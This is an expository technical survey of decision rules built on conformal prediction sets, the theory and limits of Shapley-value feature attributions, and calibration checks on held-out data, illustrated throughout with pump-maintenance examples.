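An agent needs a decision rule as well as a coverage guarantee to choose an action. Suppose the interval for a pump's remaining life is 26 to 54 days. The plant can overhaul the pump on day 20 at a cost of 2, which wastes some of its remaining life, or on day 28 at a cost of 1. If the pump fails before the overhaul, the cost is 10. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that picks the action with the least bad worst outcome inside the interval. Waiting until day 28 could cost 10, because the interval allows a failure on day 26. Overhauling on day 20 costs 2 for every failure date in the interval, so the agent chooses it, and the cost will be at most 2 in 90% of cases.

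An agent that minimizes expected cost might wait instead. If a calibrated model put the chance of a failure between the two dates at 6%, waiting would cost 0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × 1 = 1.54 on average, which is less than 2.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the worst-case rule is optimal for agents that care about a quantile of their payoff, known in finance as value at risk. Such an agent ranks actions by the payoff it can count on with a stated probability, say 90%, and ignores how bad the other 10% of cases are. If the agent knows only the prediction set and its average coverage, no other rule gives it a better quantile under the least favourable data consistent with that coverage.

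They also prove that the right sets give such an agent all the information it needs, because even knowing the true probabilities of all outcomes wouldn't let it secure a higher average quantile. To build those sets, the modeller has to know the agent's payoffs. For each pump, the modeller finds the action with the highest payoff quantile and includes in the set every outcome for which that action's payoff is at least that quantile. Coverage can differ across pumps, with less where extra coverage would reduce the agent's payoff a lot and more where it would reduce it only a little, as long as the average stays at the target.

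In a test on chest X-rays, a model chose among no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing for patients who were healthy or had one of three conditions. Choosing the action with the highest expected payoff under calibrated probabilities earned the highest average payoff, but it meant no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. The set-based method with a 98% target chose no action for fewer than 10% of them, and its average payoff was less than 5% lower. In a film-recommendation test with a 95% target, the set-based method recommended 75% fewer films that users disliked, but its average payoff was 15% lower.

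These results partly reflect the payoff table. On the X-rays, the right choice earned 10, a needless further test on a healthy patient earned 4, and a missed COVID-19 case earned 0. Best response therefore weighted a miss less than twice as heavily as a needless test. If a hospital considered a miss fifty times as bad and set the payoffs to match, best response would miss fewer cases.

The worst-case rule also depends heavily on the width of the sets. With an interval of 5 to 200 days, an agent following the rule would overhaul almost any pump at once. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that write tutoring replies without knowing which teaching strategy is right. More than half of the conformal sets of strategies included giving away the solution or offering a generic answer, and the worst-case rule led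 to replies suited to those poor strategies.

### Counting what lies outside the set

An agent that looks only inside a 95% set ignores the other 5%, however costly it may be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the ordinary aim of minimizing expected loss. They ask how high the expected loss of an action could be if the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. In the least favourable case, the worst outcome inside the set has probability 1 − α and the worst outcome outside has probability α. If the outside outcome is the costlier one, this gives:

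score = worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

If no outcome outside the prediction set has a higher loss, an action's score is the worst loss inside the set. The agent takes the action with the lowest score. When α is zero, this is the rule that Kiyani and colleagues study.

Suppose the 95% set for a pump contains only "keeps running". As before, an inspection costs 1 and a failure costs 10. Skipping the inspection scores 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and inspecting scores 1 whatever happens, so the agent skips. If a failure costs 100, skipping scores 5, so the agent inspects. The inside-only rule compares 0 with 1 in both cases, so it skips the inspection however much a failure costs.

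Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with a table that multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. The inside-only method got much worse as the error rate α grew. The method with the penalty nearly matched best response on average loss and made almost none of the worst mistakes. With the original table, the two set-based methods performed similarly, because the penalty, a small α times a modest loss, changed few decisions.

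The formula's weak point is that Wang and Dobriban derive it for sets with 95% coverage at every individual input, which no method can guarantee, but apply it to sets with 95% coverage on average. With 95% coverage across 1,000 pumps, 50 sets miss the true outcome. Suppose 600 of the sets contain both "keeps running" and "fails", so they can't miss. All 50 misses are then among the 400 pumps whose set contains only "keeps running", and 12.5% of those pumps fail. If a failure costs 10, skipping their inspections costs an average of 1.25 per pump, which is more than the inspection and well above the score of 0.5.

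### Coverage for the cases an action affects

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by requiring coverage separately for each action the agent takes. Among the pumps the agent leaves alone, at most 5% of the sets may then miss the true outcome. This requirement is the counterpart of decision calibration for prediction sets.

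The calibration is harder than for fixed groups because the sets determine which pumps the agent leaves alone, and those pumps determine how wide the sets must be. The method solves both problems together, but it can make the agent too cautious. If a specialized treatment works well on a few easy cases and badly elsewhere, the cases near the boundary can force wider sets, and the agent then falls back on a safe default more often than it needs to. On two real datasets, the method had much lower miss rates for each action than ordinary conformal methods, and its payoffs remained competitive.

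When the action changes the outcome, the agent needs a separate interval for each action. One set is enough for the inspection problem, because whether a pump would fail if left alone doesn't depend on the agent's decision. But if the plant must choose between two repairs, the pump's remaining life depends on the choice. Having 90% coverage for each repair separately is not enough, because an agent that picks the repair with the better-looking interval tends to pick intervals that are too optimistic. If the misses for the two repairs fall on different pumps, the interval it relies on could miss 20% of the time.

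*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) proves that the worst-case rule is again optimal if the interval for the repair the agent chooses contains the outcome of that repair 90% of the time. The paper's method constructs such intervals from past data. In simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, it produced higher payoffs than existing methods and maintained its coverage, while methods that ignored the effect of the action had lower payoffs and worse coverage.

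### The case against sets

Hullman, Wu and colleagues argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that coverage is a poor fit for many decision makers' goals. A set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so a reader who wants the lowest average loss has no single correct way to use it.

A fleet of pumps illustrates their point. Suppose that over a month 97% of the pumps keep running, 2% fail from bearing wear and 1% fail from a seal leak, and that the 95% set for one pump is "keeps running or bearing wear". One reader splits the probability evenly between the two members, puts the chance of failure at 50% and orders an inspection. Another reader spreads 95% over the members in proportion to their usual frequency and gives the remaining 5% to the seal leak. This gives a 7% chance of failure, which is below the reader's 10% threshold for inspection, so the reader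 waits. Hullman and colleagues list both strategies among those that people might plausibly follow, but neither is sound. The second reader has raised the chance of a seal leak from 1% to 5% based on a set that excludes it.

A calibrated probability avoids this ambiguity, at least for a reader with no other information, and keeps distinctions that a set removes. Two pumps with failure chances of 0.1% and 4% can both receive the 95% set "keeps running". Suppose an inspection costs 1 and a failure costs 50. Skipping the inspection then costs 0.05 on average for the first pump and 2 for the second, so an agent with the probabilities inspects only the second. Under the rule with the outside penalty, skipping scores 2.5 for both pumps, so the agent inspects both. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, grading the evidence against each outcome instead of only listing outcomes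 as in or out. This gives decision makers more detailed bounds on their losses.

Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that calibrated probabilities also have limits when there are many classes or when readers have information of their own. They accept that worst-case reasoning may suit some medical decisions and that a short list may help a busy reader focus on a few possibilities, but experiments are needed to determine whether people decide better with sets.

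The objection is right for the pump-inspection problem. The outcome is yes or no, so calibration is practical, and the plant makes hundreds of similar decisions, so minimizing average cost makes sense. Plants with different failure costs can also use the same probability, whereas the sets that Kiyani and colleagues prove optimal fit only one payoff table. They leave open whether a single prediction could serve many risk-averse agents.

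Prediction sets have the advantage over full probability distributions when the agent must limit how often something goes wrong, when many outcomes are possible, or when there is no reason to trust the model's probabilities. Suppose a technician is driving to a remote pump that could have any of 30 faults. Calibrating a full distribution over those faults would take more records than most plants have. The technician can instead load the parts for every fault in a 90% prediction set and, if the pump is exchangeable with those in the calibration records, will have the right part on nine visits out of ten.

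## What the theory of feature attribution shows

The theory of feature attribution is mainly about Shapley values, and much of it concerns choices that a reader can't see in the final numbers.

### The Shapley formula for two features

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for games in which players earn a payoff together. Let v(S) be the payoff that a group S can earn. With two players, player 1's share is

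φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The first bracket is what player 1 adds by joining before player 2, and the second is what player 1 adds by joining after. With more players, the rule averages a player's contribution over every order in which the group could form. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions, and this rule is the only way of sharing the full payoff that meets all of them. Players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's shares in two games add up to their share in the combined game.

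For a predictive model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Most models can't run with an input missing, so v(S) has to be defined for cases where only some features are known. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features and supplies algorithms to estimate it. SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average output, as the three contributions in the opening example do. This property is called additivity, completeness, efficiency or local accuracy.

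Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive method produces attributions that, together with a baseline, sum to the model's output, gives absent features zero, and never lowers a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof takes as given the function v, which assigns a value to each subset of features, and a different v can produce different attributions.

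### Two ways to remove a feature

Suppose a model uses a pump's vibration reading as its risk score and ignores temperature. In this fleet of pumps, the temperature reading always equals the vibration reading. Both average 0, and both are 1 for the pump being explained. The model's output for that pump is therefore 1 above its average output, and a feature attribution method divides this difference between the two features.

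Interventional removal fills in a missing reading with values from the whole fleet, regardless of the known readings. Conditional removal uses values only from pumps that share the known readings. The results differ when a pump's temperature is known to be 1 and its vibration is missing. Vibration averages 0 across the fleet, so interventional removal gives an output of 0. Every pump with a temperature of 1 also has a vibration of 1, so conditional removal gives 1.

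| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only vibration known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only temperature known | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to vibration | 1 | ½ |
| Attribution to temperature | 0 | ½ |

Vibration receives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 under interventional removal and ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ under conditional removal. Both pairs of attributions sum to 1, so the additivity rule doesn't determine which pair is right.

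*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a case like this to argue for interventional removal, because the model ignores temperature. It also points out that the original SHAP paper defined its values conditionally but approximated them interventionally, by treating the features as independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two kinds of removal generally agree only if the features are independent. If a plant reports "SHAP values" without naming the kind of removal, its readers therefore can't be sure what the numbers mean.

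Interventional removal tests the model on pumps that can't exist, such as one with a vibration of 0 and a temperature of 1. The training data contain no such pump, so the model's output for it is arbitrary, yet that output affects the attribution. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations looked fair.

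Conditional removal avoids impossible pumps, but it requires knowing how the missing features vary for every possible set of known features. With 20 features there are about a million such sets. Analysts usually don't know these distributions and must approximate them, a problem described in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data.

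Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model multiplies vibration by load, which are independent and both average 0. For this pump both equal 1, so the output is 1 and each feature receives ½. If the analyst also lists a second load sensor that always matches the first, vibration's share rises to ⅔ and each load sensor gets ⅙. The total credit for load falls from ½ to ⅓, although the model's predictions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula and warn that two fairness audits of the same model could differ for this reason alone.

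### What the numbers describe

An attribution describes one model's output relative to a chosen baseline. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its baseline average. Suppose each mm/s of vibration adds 2 percentage points to the prediction. For a pump at 3 mm/s, vibration contributes +4 points if the baseline is a fleet averaging 1 mm/s, and −2 points if the baseline is a group of worn pumps averaging 4 mm/s.

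Feature attributions do not identify causes in the world. Suppose a worn bearing raises both vibration and temperature. A rubber mount that damps the vibration would lower the model's output but leave the bearing just as worn. The word "interventional" refers only to changing the model's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a variant that includes known causal relations between the features, but someone has to supply those relations.

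An attribution also does not show how changing a feature would affect the prediction. Kumar and colleagues take the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A case with x = 1 has an output of 2 and an attribution of +2. Any change to x would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum, although a reader might take the positive attribution to mean that a higher x would raise it.

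Finally, attributions do not show how reliable a prediction is. Suppose two pumps have the same vibration and temperature, but one moves water and the other slurry. A model that ignores the fluid predicts 40 days of life for both and gives them identical interventional attributions. Calibrating intervals separately for the two groups, as in the earlier example, gives 28 to 52 days for the water pump and 5 to 75 for the slurry pump. The Shapley formula uses the model, the baseline and the readings, but not the actual outcomes, so the attributions would add up correctly even for a model trained on randomly shuffled failure records.

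### The impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can reveal how a model behaves near a particular case, for example whether a slightly higher vibration reading would raise or lower the predicted risk. Their theorem covers every method that is additive and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. For any test that uses only the attribution, the theorem states

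specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When the question is whether risk rises or falls with vibration, specificity is the guaranteed chance of a correct answer if risk rises, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance if risk falls. A coin toss that ignores the model is already right half the time in each case, so the two chances sum to 1.

Models whose only feature is vibration illustrate the proof. In these models, additivity forces the attribution to equal the output minus the fleet's average output. Suppose two models both return 5% for a pump at 3 mm/s. Between 2.5 and 3.5 mm/s, one rises from 4% to 6% and the other falls from 6% to 4%. Outside that range, their outputs can be whatever brings each model's fleet average to 2%. Vibration then gets +3 points in both models, although a slight increase in vibration would raise one output and lower the other. Conversely, two models that return 5% at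 3 mm/s and are identical between 2.5 and 3.5 mm/s can have fleet averages of 2% and 8%, which gives attributions of +3 and −3 points.

The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the pump with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, because their slope is the same everywhere. Some later papers wrongly describe the result as a conflict between additivity and linearity, but SHAP has both properties.

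The guarantee is also worst-case, so it does not establish how often attributions mislead in practice. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. In their experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in most cases.

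Kumar and colleagues consider Shapley's condition on combined games natural for additive models but hard to justify for others. If a model multiplies independent features that each average 0, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For example, when two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature receives ½.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva show that exact Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. They define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would become insufficient if any member were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

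*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) contains a small model that can be adapted to pumps. The adapted model returns 4% for any pump at full speed, 1% for a cool pump at half speed and 5% for a hot pump at half speed. The four combinations of speed and temperature are equally common, so the average output is 3.5%. For a hot pump at full speed, temperature is irrelevant because full speed alone guarantees the 4%. Yet temperature's attribution is +0.5 points and speed's is 0. Knowing the speed raises the expected output from 3.5% to 4% if the temperature is unknown, but lowers it from 4.5% to 4% if the pump is already known to be hot, so the two contributions cancel. Temperature's attribution is positive because temperature changes the output at half speed.

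*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, not just in tiny tables, and Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in continuous models. How much these failures matter depends on the reader's question. If a technician asks why this pump's 4% is above the fleet's 3.5%, temperature is a reasonable part of the answer, because hot pumps average 4.5%. If the technician wants to lower the prediction, the attribution points to temperature, the one reading that can't lower it while the pump runs at full speed.

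### Replies and surviving uses

The critics have narrowed their claim. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", while *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the failures solely to the choice of v. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise defend Shapley values with a new definition of v, in which v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the speed example this gives speed 1 and temperature 0. However, the new scores always sum to 1, so they no longer divide up the 0.5-point difference between the pump and the fleet. For numerical outputs, someone must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction.

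Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional values suit questions about a model and conditional values suit questions about the data. In one example, a model estimated loan applicants' risk of default, and each applicant's features were set to the average one at a time, starting with the highest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by interventional values than by conditional values. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. Conditional rankings recovered more of the 40 genes because conditional values also give credit to genes that the model left out but that correlate with genes it used.

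Both examples use linear models, which limits what they show. In a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution equals the change in the prediction when the feature is set to its average, so the loan result follows almost directly from the formula. That result does not carry over to neural networks, where Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies.

Interventional values can still expose an input that a model shouldn't use. An unused feature always gets 0, so if a work-order number gets a nonzero exact value, the model depends on it somewhere. But a value of 0 doesn't prove that the model ignores an input, as the speed example shows. Conditional values can reveal proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and body mass index still received credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. This could help an auditor looking for hidden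 dependence on a protected characteristic, although simple correlations can find proxies too.

To find out what would change a prediction, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect the effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and never report an effect that isn't there. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and checking ten features together takes about 20,000.

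### How uncertain an attribution is

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of features. Computing them is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so no known method is fast for every model. Most software therefore estimates them. A simple estimator adds features in random orders and averages each feature's contribution across those orders.

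It is easy to compute a confidence interval for this sampling error. If the contribution of vibration varies across orders with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error after 100 orders is 3/√100 = 0.3. An estimate of +4 then has a 95% interval of about 3.4 to 4.6. Running 10,000 orders would make the interval ten times narrower. Létoffé and colleagues use a sampling algorithm with a guaranteed error bound for their corrected scores. Estimates of conditional values take longer to converge, and Chen and colleagues found that convergence slowed as features became more correlated.

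An interval of this kind covers only the error from drawing too few orders. It leaves out errors in the estimated conditional distributions, which more orders can't reduce, and the possibility that an equally good model would have given a different answer. In the example with copied readings, a model that used only temperature would make the same predictions for every real pump, but interventional removal would give temperature 1 and vibration 0.

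*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a theorem, checked in the proof language Lean, about ranking features by overall importance. If equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. This is because a faithful ranking must change when the models' order changes, while a fixed ranking of the two features must contradict some of the models. For interchangeable features, retraining with a new random seed reverses the order half the time.

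Their remedy gives up completeness. They retrain the model many times, average the importance scores and report a tie when the difference between two features is within the noise. Suppose that across 25 retrained models, vibration's importance exceeds temperature's by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The test statistic is 0.3 / (2/√25) = 0.75, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the engineers should report a tie. By the paper's formula, 2.71 × 2² / 0.3², it would take about 120 models to rank the pair reliably. But the average describes what this training procedure tends to produce, and the plant runs only one of those models. If that model relies entirely on temperature, the reported tie is wrong for that model.

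### Attributing the uncertainty itself

The Shapley formula works for any number a model returns, so engineers can apply it to the width of an interval. In the water and slurry example, the interval is 24 days wide for a water pump and 70 days wide for a slurry pump. If 90% of the pumps move water, the average width is 28.6 days. For a slurry pump, the formula attributes the entire difference of +41.4 days to the fluid, even though the fluid has no effect on the predicted life. The maintenance agent can use this result to see why the interval is wide, which it could not learn from the ordinary attribution. The idea has a precedent in statistics, where Owen and Prieur applied the Shapley value to the variance of a function's output in 2017, as Kumar and colleagues recount.

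Interventional and conditional removal still give different attributions for correlated features, and the attribution still explains the width the model outputs, whether or not it is correct. If the intervals for slurry pumps are too narrow, the fluid's contribution will also be too small.

### Predictors with random output

Shapley's proofs assume that v(S) is a fixed number, but a language model can return a different answer to the same prompt each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which of the proven properties then fail. It treats parts of the prompt as features and converts each answer to a number, which in the experiments is the answer's similarity to the answer to the full prompt. These attributions therefore concern what the model wrote, not whether it was correct.

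Suppose a language model diagnoses a pump from an alarm and a technician's note. The payoff is 0 with neither, 0.2 with the note alone and 1 with both. With the alarm alone, it is 0.6 on one call and 0.8 on another. If the program uses 0.6 to compute the alarm's share and makes a new call for the note's share, the alarm gets ½(0.6) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.7 and the note gets ½(0.2) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.2. The shares sum to 0.9 instead of 1 because the two values for the alarm alone differ and so don't cancel.

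Storing each answer and reusing it restores the additivity rule. With a stored 0.6, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. If the model had returned 0.8, the shares would have been 0.8 and 0.2. Both results look exact, and Naudot and colleagues warn that this makes the model seem less random than it is. Averaging several calls for each combination reduces the noise but doesn't restore additivity unless the program reuses the averages.

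The rule that a useless feature gets zero attribution still holds formally, but it applies only if adding the feature leaves every measured payoff unchanged. This will seldom happen when answers vary randomly, so an irrelevant sentence in the prompt will usually receive some small weight.

The number of calls required limits the remedies. Ten features require 10,240 calls if the program makes a new call each time, or 1,024 if it stores the answers. Removing one feature at a time takes 11 calls but breaks additivity. If the diagnosis needs both the alarm and the note, removing either one destroys it, so each gets full credit and the total is 2 instead of 1. Naudot and colleagues test a compromise that applies the formula to three neighbouring features at a time. It takes 64 calls for ten features, but two features that contribute equally can receive different shares. To measure how much attributions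 computed from stored answers vary, an engineer would have to repeat all 1,024 calls several times, clearing the store each time.

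## How calibration is checked on held-out data

Checks on held-out data use pumps that the engineers kept out of both training and calibration. These checks are easy to compute, but each can miss errors that matter to a reader, and a small sample can make a good model look bad.

### Stated probabilities

Take 1,000 held-out pumps that the plant left alone for 30 days. The model gave each of them one of three probabilities of failure:

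| Stated probability | Pumps | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| 20% | 100 | 22 | 22% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the stated probability, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The middle point, for the 300 pumps with a stated failure probability of 5%, is far above the diagonal. Chance can't explain the gap, because if the true failure rate were 5%, the number of failures would vary around 15 with a standard deviation of about 4. For the 100 pumps at 20%, 22 failures is within the range expected by chance.

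If a model returns many different values, testers first group the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10%. ECE then weights the gap in each bin b by the bin's share of the n cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed rate in b − average stated probability in b|

The ECE for the table is 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.4 percentage points, or 0.034. Despite this seemingly small error, the maintenance agent, whose inspection threshold is 10%, wrongly leaves the 300 pumps in the middle row alone. As in the earlier example, each one costs €500 more than an inspection would have, so the plant loses €150,000. A large ECE can also be harmless if the true rates are on the same side of the agent's threshold as the stated ones.

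ECE is biased upwards in small samples because it averages absolute gaps, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model with forecasts all near 0.5 is tested on 300 cases in 15 bins of 20, the observed rate in each bin has a standard deviation of √(0.25/20) = 0.11, and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that. The measured ECE is therefore about 0.09, although the true calibration error is zero. With 2,000 cases in each bin, it would be about 0.009.

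Using fewer bins reduces this noise but hides errors that cancel. In the earlier example, 100 pumps given 2% fail at 6% and 100 given 8% fail at 4%. A single bin from 0 to 10% shows no error, because the average prediction and the overall failure rate are both 5%. Testers can measure the noise by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the model's own probabilities, which makes the model calibrated by construction, and computing the ECE each time. If the real ECE falls within the range of the simulated ones, the test has found no evidence of miscalibration.

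For predictions with several labels, the usual version of ECE uses only the probability of the top label. In *TabReliBench*, a benchmark for models that predict from tables, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also compute a classwise ECE, which repeats the check for every label. Classwise ECE is necessary for a fleet in which 97% of pumps are healthy, because the top label is nearly always "healthy" and top-label ECE barely tests the probabilities for a seal leak.

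### Proper scores

Because a model that returns the fleet's average passes every calibration check, testers also use scores that reward informative predictions, such as the Brier score. If a group with stated probability p fails at rate q, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This is lowest when p = q. A score is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected result.

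The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.066. Predicting the fleet's average of 7.5% for every pump would be perfectly calibrated but score slightly worse, at 0.069. The model also leads to better decisions here. An agent using its three predicted probabilities pays €630,000 for 100 inspections and 53 failures, whereas an agent using the constant 7.5% would inspect no pumps and pay €750,000 for 75 failures. If the engineers replaced the three probabilities with the observed rates, the agent would pay only €480,000.

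The Brier score alone doesn't show whether recalibration would improve a model's predictions, because it combines miscalibration with randomness in outcomes that no model can remove. It also depends on how common failures are. In a fleet where 1% of pumps fail, a model that predicts a 1% chance of failure for every pump already scores about 0.01.

Log loss, another proper score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a pump fails after the model gave it a 0.1% chance of failure, the log loss is 6.9, compared with 3.0 if the model gave it 5%. The Brier scores are much closer, at 0.998 and 0.90. The difference matters at a plant where a failure costs 100 times as much as an inspection, because a 5% prediction would have triggered an inspection there and a 0.1% prediction would not. But a single failure after a prediction of 0% makes the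 average log loss infinite.

### Intervals and quantiles

To test a 90% interval, engineers count how often it contains the true outcome. With 1,000 held-out cases, the standard error of that share is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so an observed 87% is strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow. For a subgroup of 50 slurry pumps, the standard error is 4.2 points, so even 82% would be weak evidence. The formula assumes independent cases. A thousand forecasts for the same 20 pumps contain much less information than a thousand independent cases, because if the model overestimates a pump's life today, it will probably do so again tomorrow.

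An interval can have the right coverage even when both its ends are wrong. If 10% of pumps fail before the lower end of a 90% interval and none outlast the upper end, coverage is 90%, but early failures are twice as frequent as the stated 5%. For this reason, *$t_0$* (2026), a paper on a forecasting model of the same name, reports coverage for each quantile as well as for the bands between them. The model's two bands fell short of their nominal coverage by 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points.

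Any method can reach 90% coverage if its intervals are wide enough, so testers compare widths between methods with similar coverage. The interval score combines width and coverage, and lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 (2/0.1) times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. If a pump lasts 60 days, an interval of 30 to 55 days scores 25 + 20 × 5 = 125, and one of 25 to 65 days scores 40.

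The quantile loss (or pinball loss) does the same for a single quantile. If the predicted 5% quantile of a pump's lifetime is 30 days, a pump that lasts 40 days adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the loss, and one that lasts 20 days adds 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Because of this asymmetry, predicting the true 5% quantile gives the lowest loss on average. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average of this loss over all quantile levels. For a forecast that is a single number, it equals the absolute error.

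All three measures reward accuracy as well as calibration, and accuracy often dominates. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasting models on blood-glucose readings. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, scored best on a version of the quantile loss but was not the best calibrated. The paper measured calibration alone with the probabilistic calibration error, which is the average gap between each quantile's level and the share of outcomes below that quantile, over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. The error runs from 0 to 0.5, and the paper regards values below 0.05 as much better than values above 0.15.

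### Subgroups

Averages can make the worse method look better. For the water and slurry pumps in the section on intervals, a single margin of 14 days gives intervals 28 days wide, while calibrating the two groups separately gives an average width of 28.6 days. Both methods reach 90% coverage overall, so the single margin would look slightly better on overall coverage and average width, even if it covers far fewer of the slurry pumps.

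Engineers should choose the groups before they look at the results. Even if true coverage is 90% everywhere, the worst of 20 groups of 50 pumps will typically show about 82% by chance. When engineers don't know which groups are likely to have poor coverage, they can search for the worst one in part of the held-out data and measure its coverage on the rest, so the search doesn't bias the measurement. Zhao and colleagues use a check of this kind, worst-slab coverage, in *TabReliBench*. A slab is a slice through the space of input features.

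### Measures that limit a reader's loss

ECE on exact probabilities limits how much any reader can lose by trusting a model, but a sample can't give a reliable estimate of it. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure actionable if a small value limits readers' losses, and testable if a finite sample gives a good estimate of it.

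Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can fully have both properties, using the example of a perfectly calibrated model. Its probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and no two cases in a sample share the same value. A reader's loss is the squared difference between the probability they name and the outcome. Within the sample, someone with hindsight could replace 0.4127 with 1 because that pump failed, replace 0.5381 with 0 because that one didn't, and so on, until the loss was zero. Every stated value is at least 1/3 away from its outcome, so the replacements reduce the loss by at least 1/9 per case. A measure that limits every reader's loss must therefore be at least 1/9 on this sample, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. A larger sample wouldn't change this, since each new case would have its own value too.

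The distance from calibration, which measures how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated, is testable, but a small distance does not guarantee good decisions. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which it is tiny and decisions are as bad as possible. In a version of their example with pumps, 75 of 100 pumps will fail, and the model returns 74.9% for those 75 and 75.1% for the 25 healthy ones. Moving every forecast by 0.1 percentage points would make the model calibrated. Yet an agent that replaces every pump with a forecast above 75% would replace all the healthy pumps and none of the others.

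Their own solution is the cutoff calibration error. It is the largest total bias over any interval I of stated probabilities:

max over I of |E[(y − p) · 1(p in I)]|

To compute it, a tester sorts the cases by stated probability and keeps a running total of outcome minus stated probability. The result is the largest difference between any two points of that total, divided by the number of cases. For the table above, the total goes from 0 to 2, 32 and 34, which gives 34/1,000 = 0.034. The pumps at 2% and 8%, whose errors cancelled out in a single bin, have an error of 0.02 by this measure.

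The guarantee applies to readers making a yes-or-no decision. If such a reader reinterprets the probabilities without ever treating a higher stated probability as a lower risk, they can save at most twice the cutoff error times the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed failure. At the plant, a false alarm wastes €1,000 and a missed failure costs €9,000 more than an inspection, so the limit is 2 × 0.034 × €10,000 = €680 per pump. The actual loss was €150 per pump.

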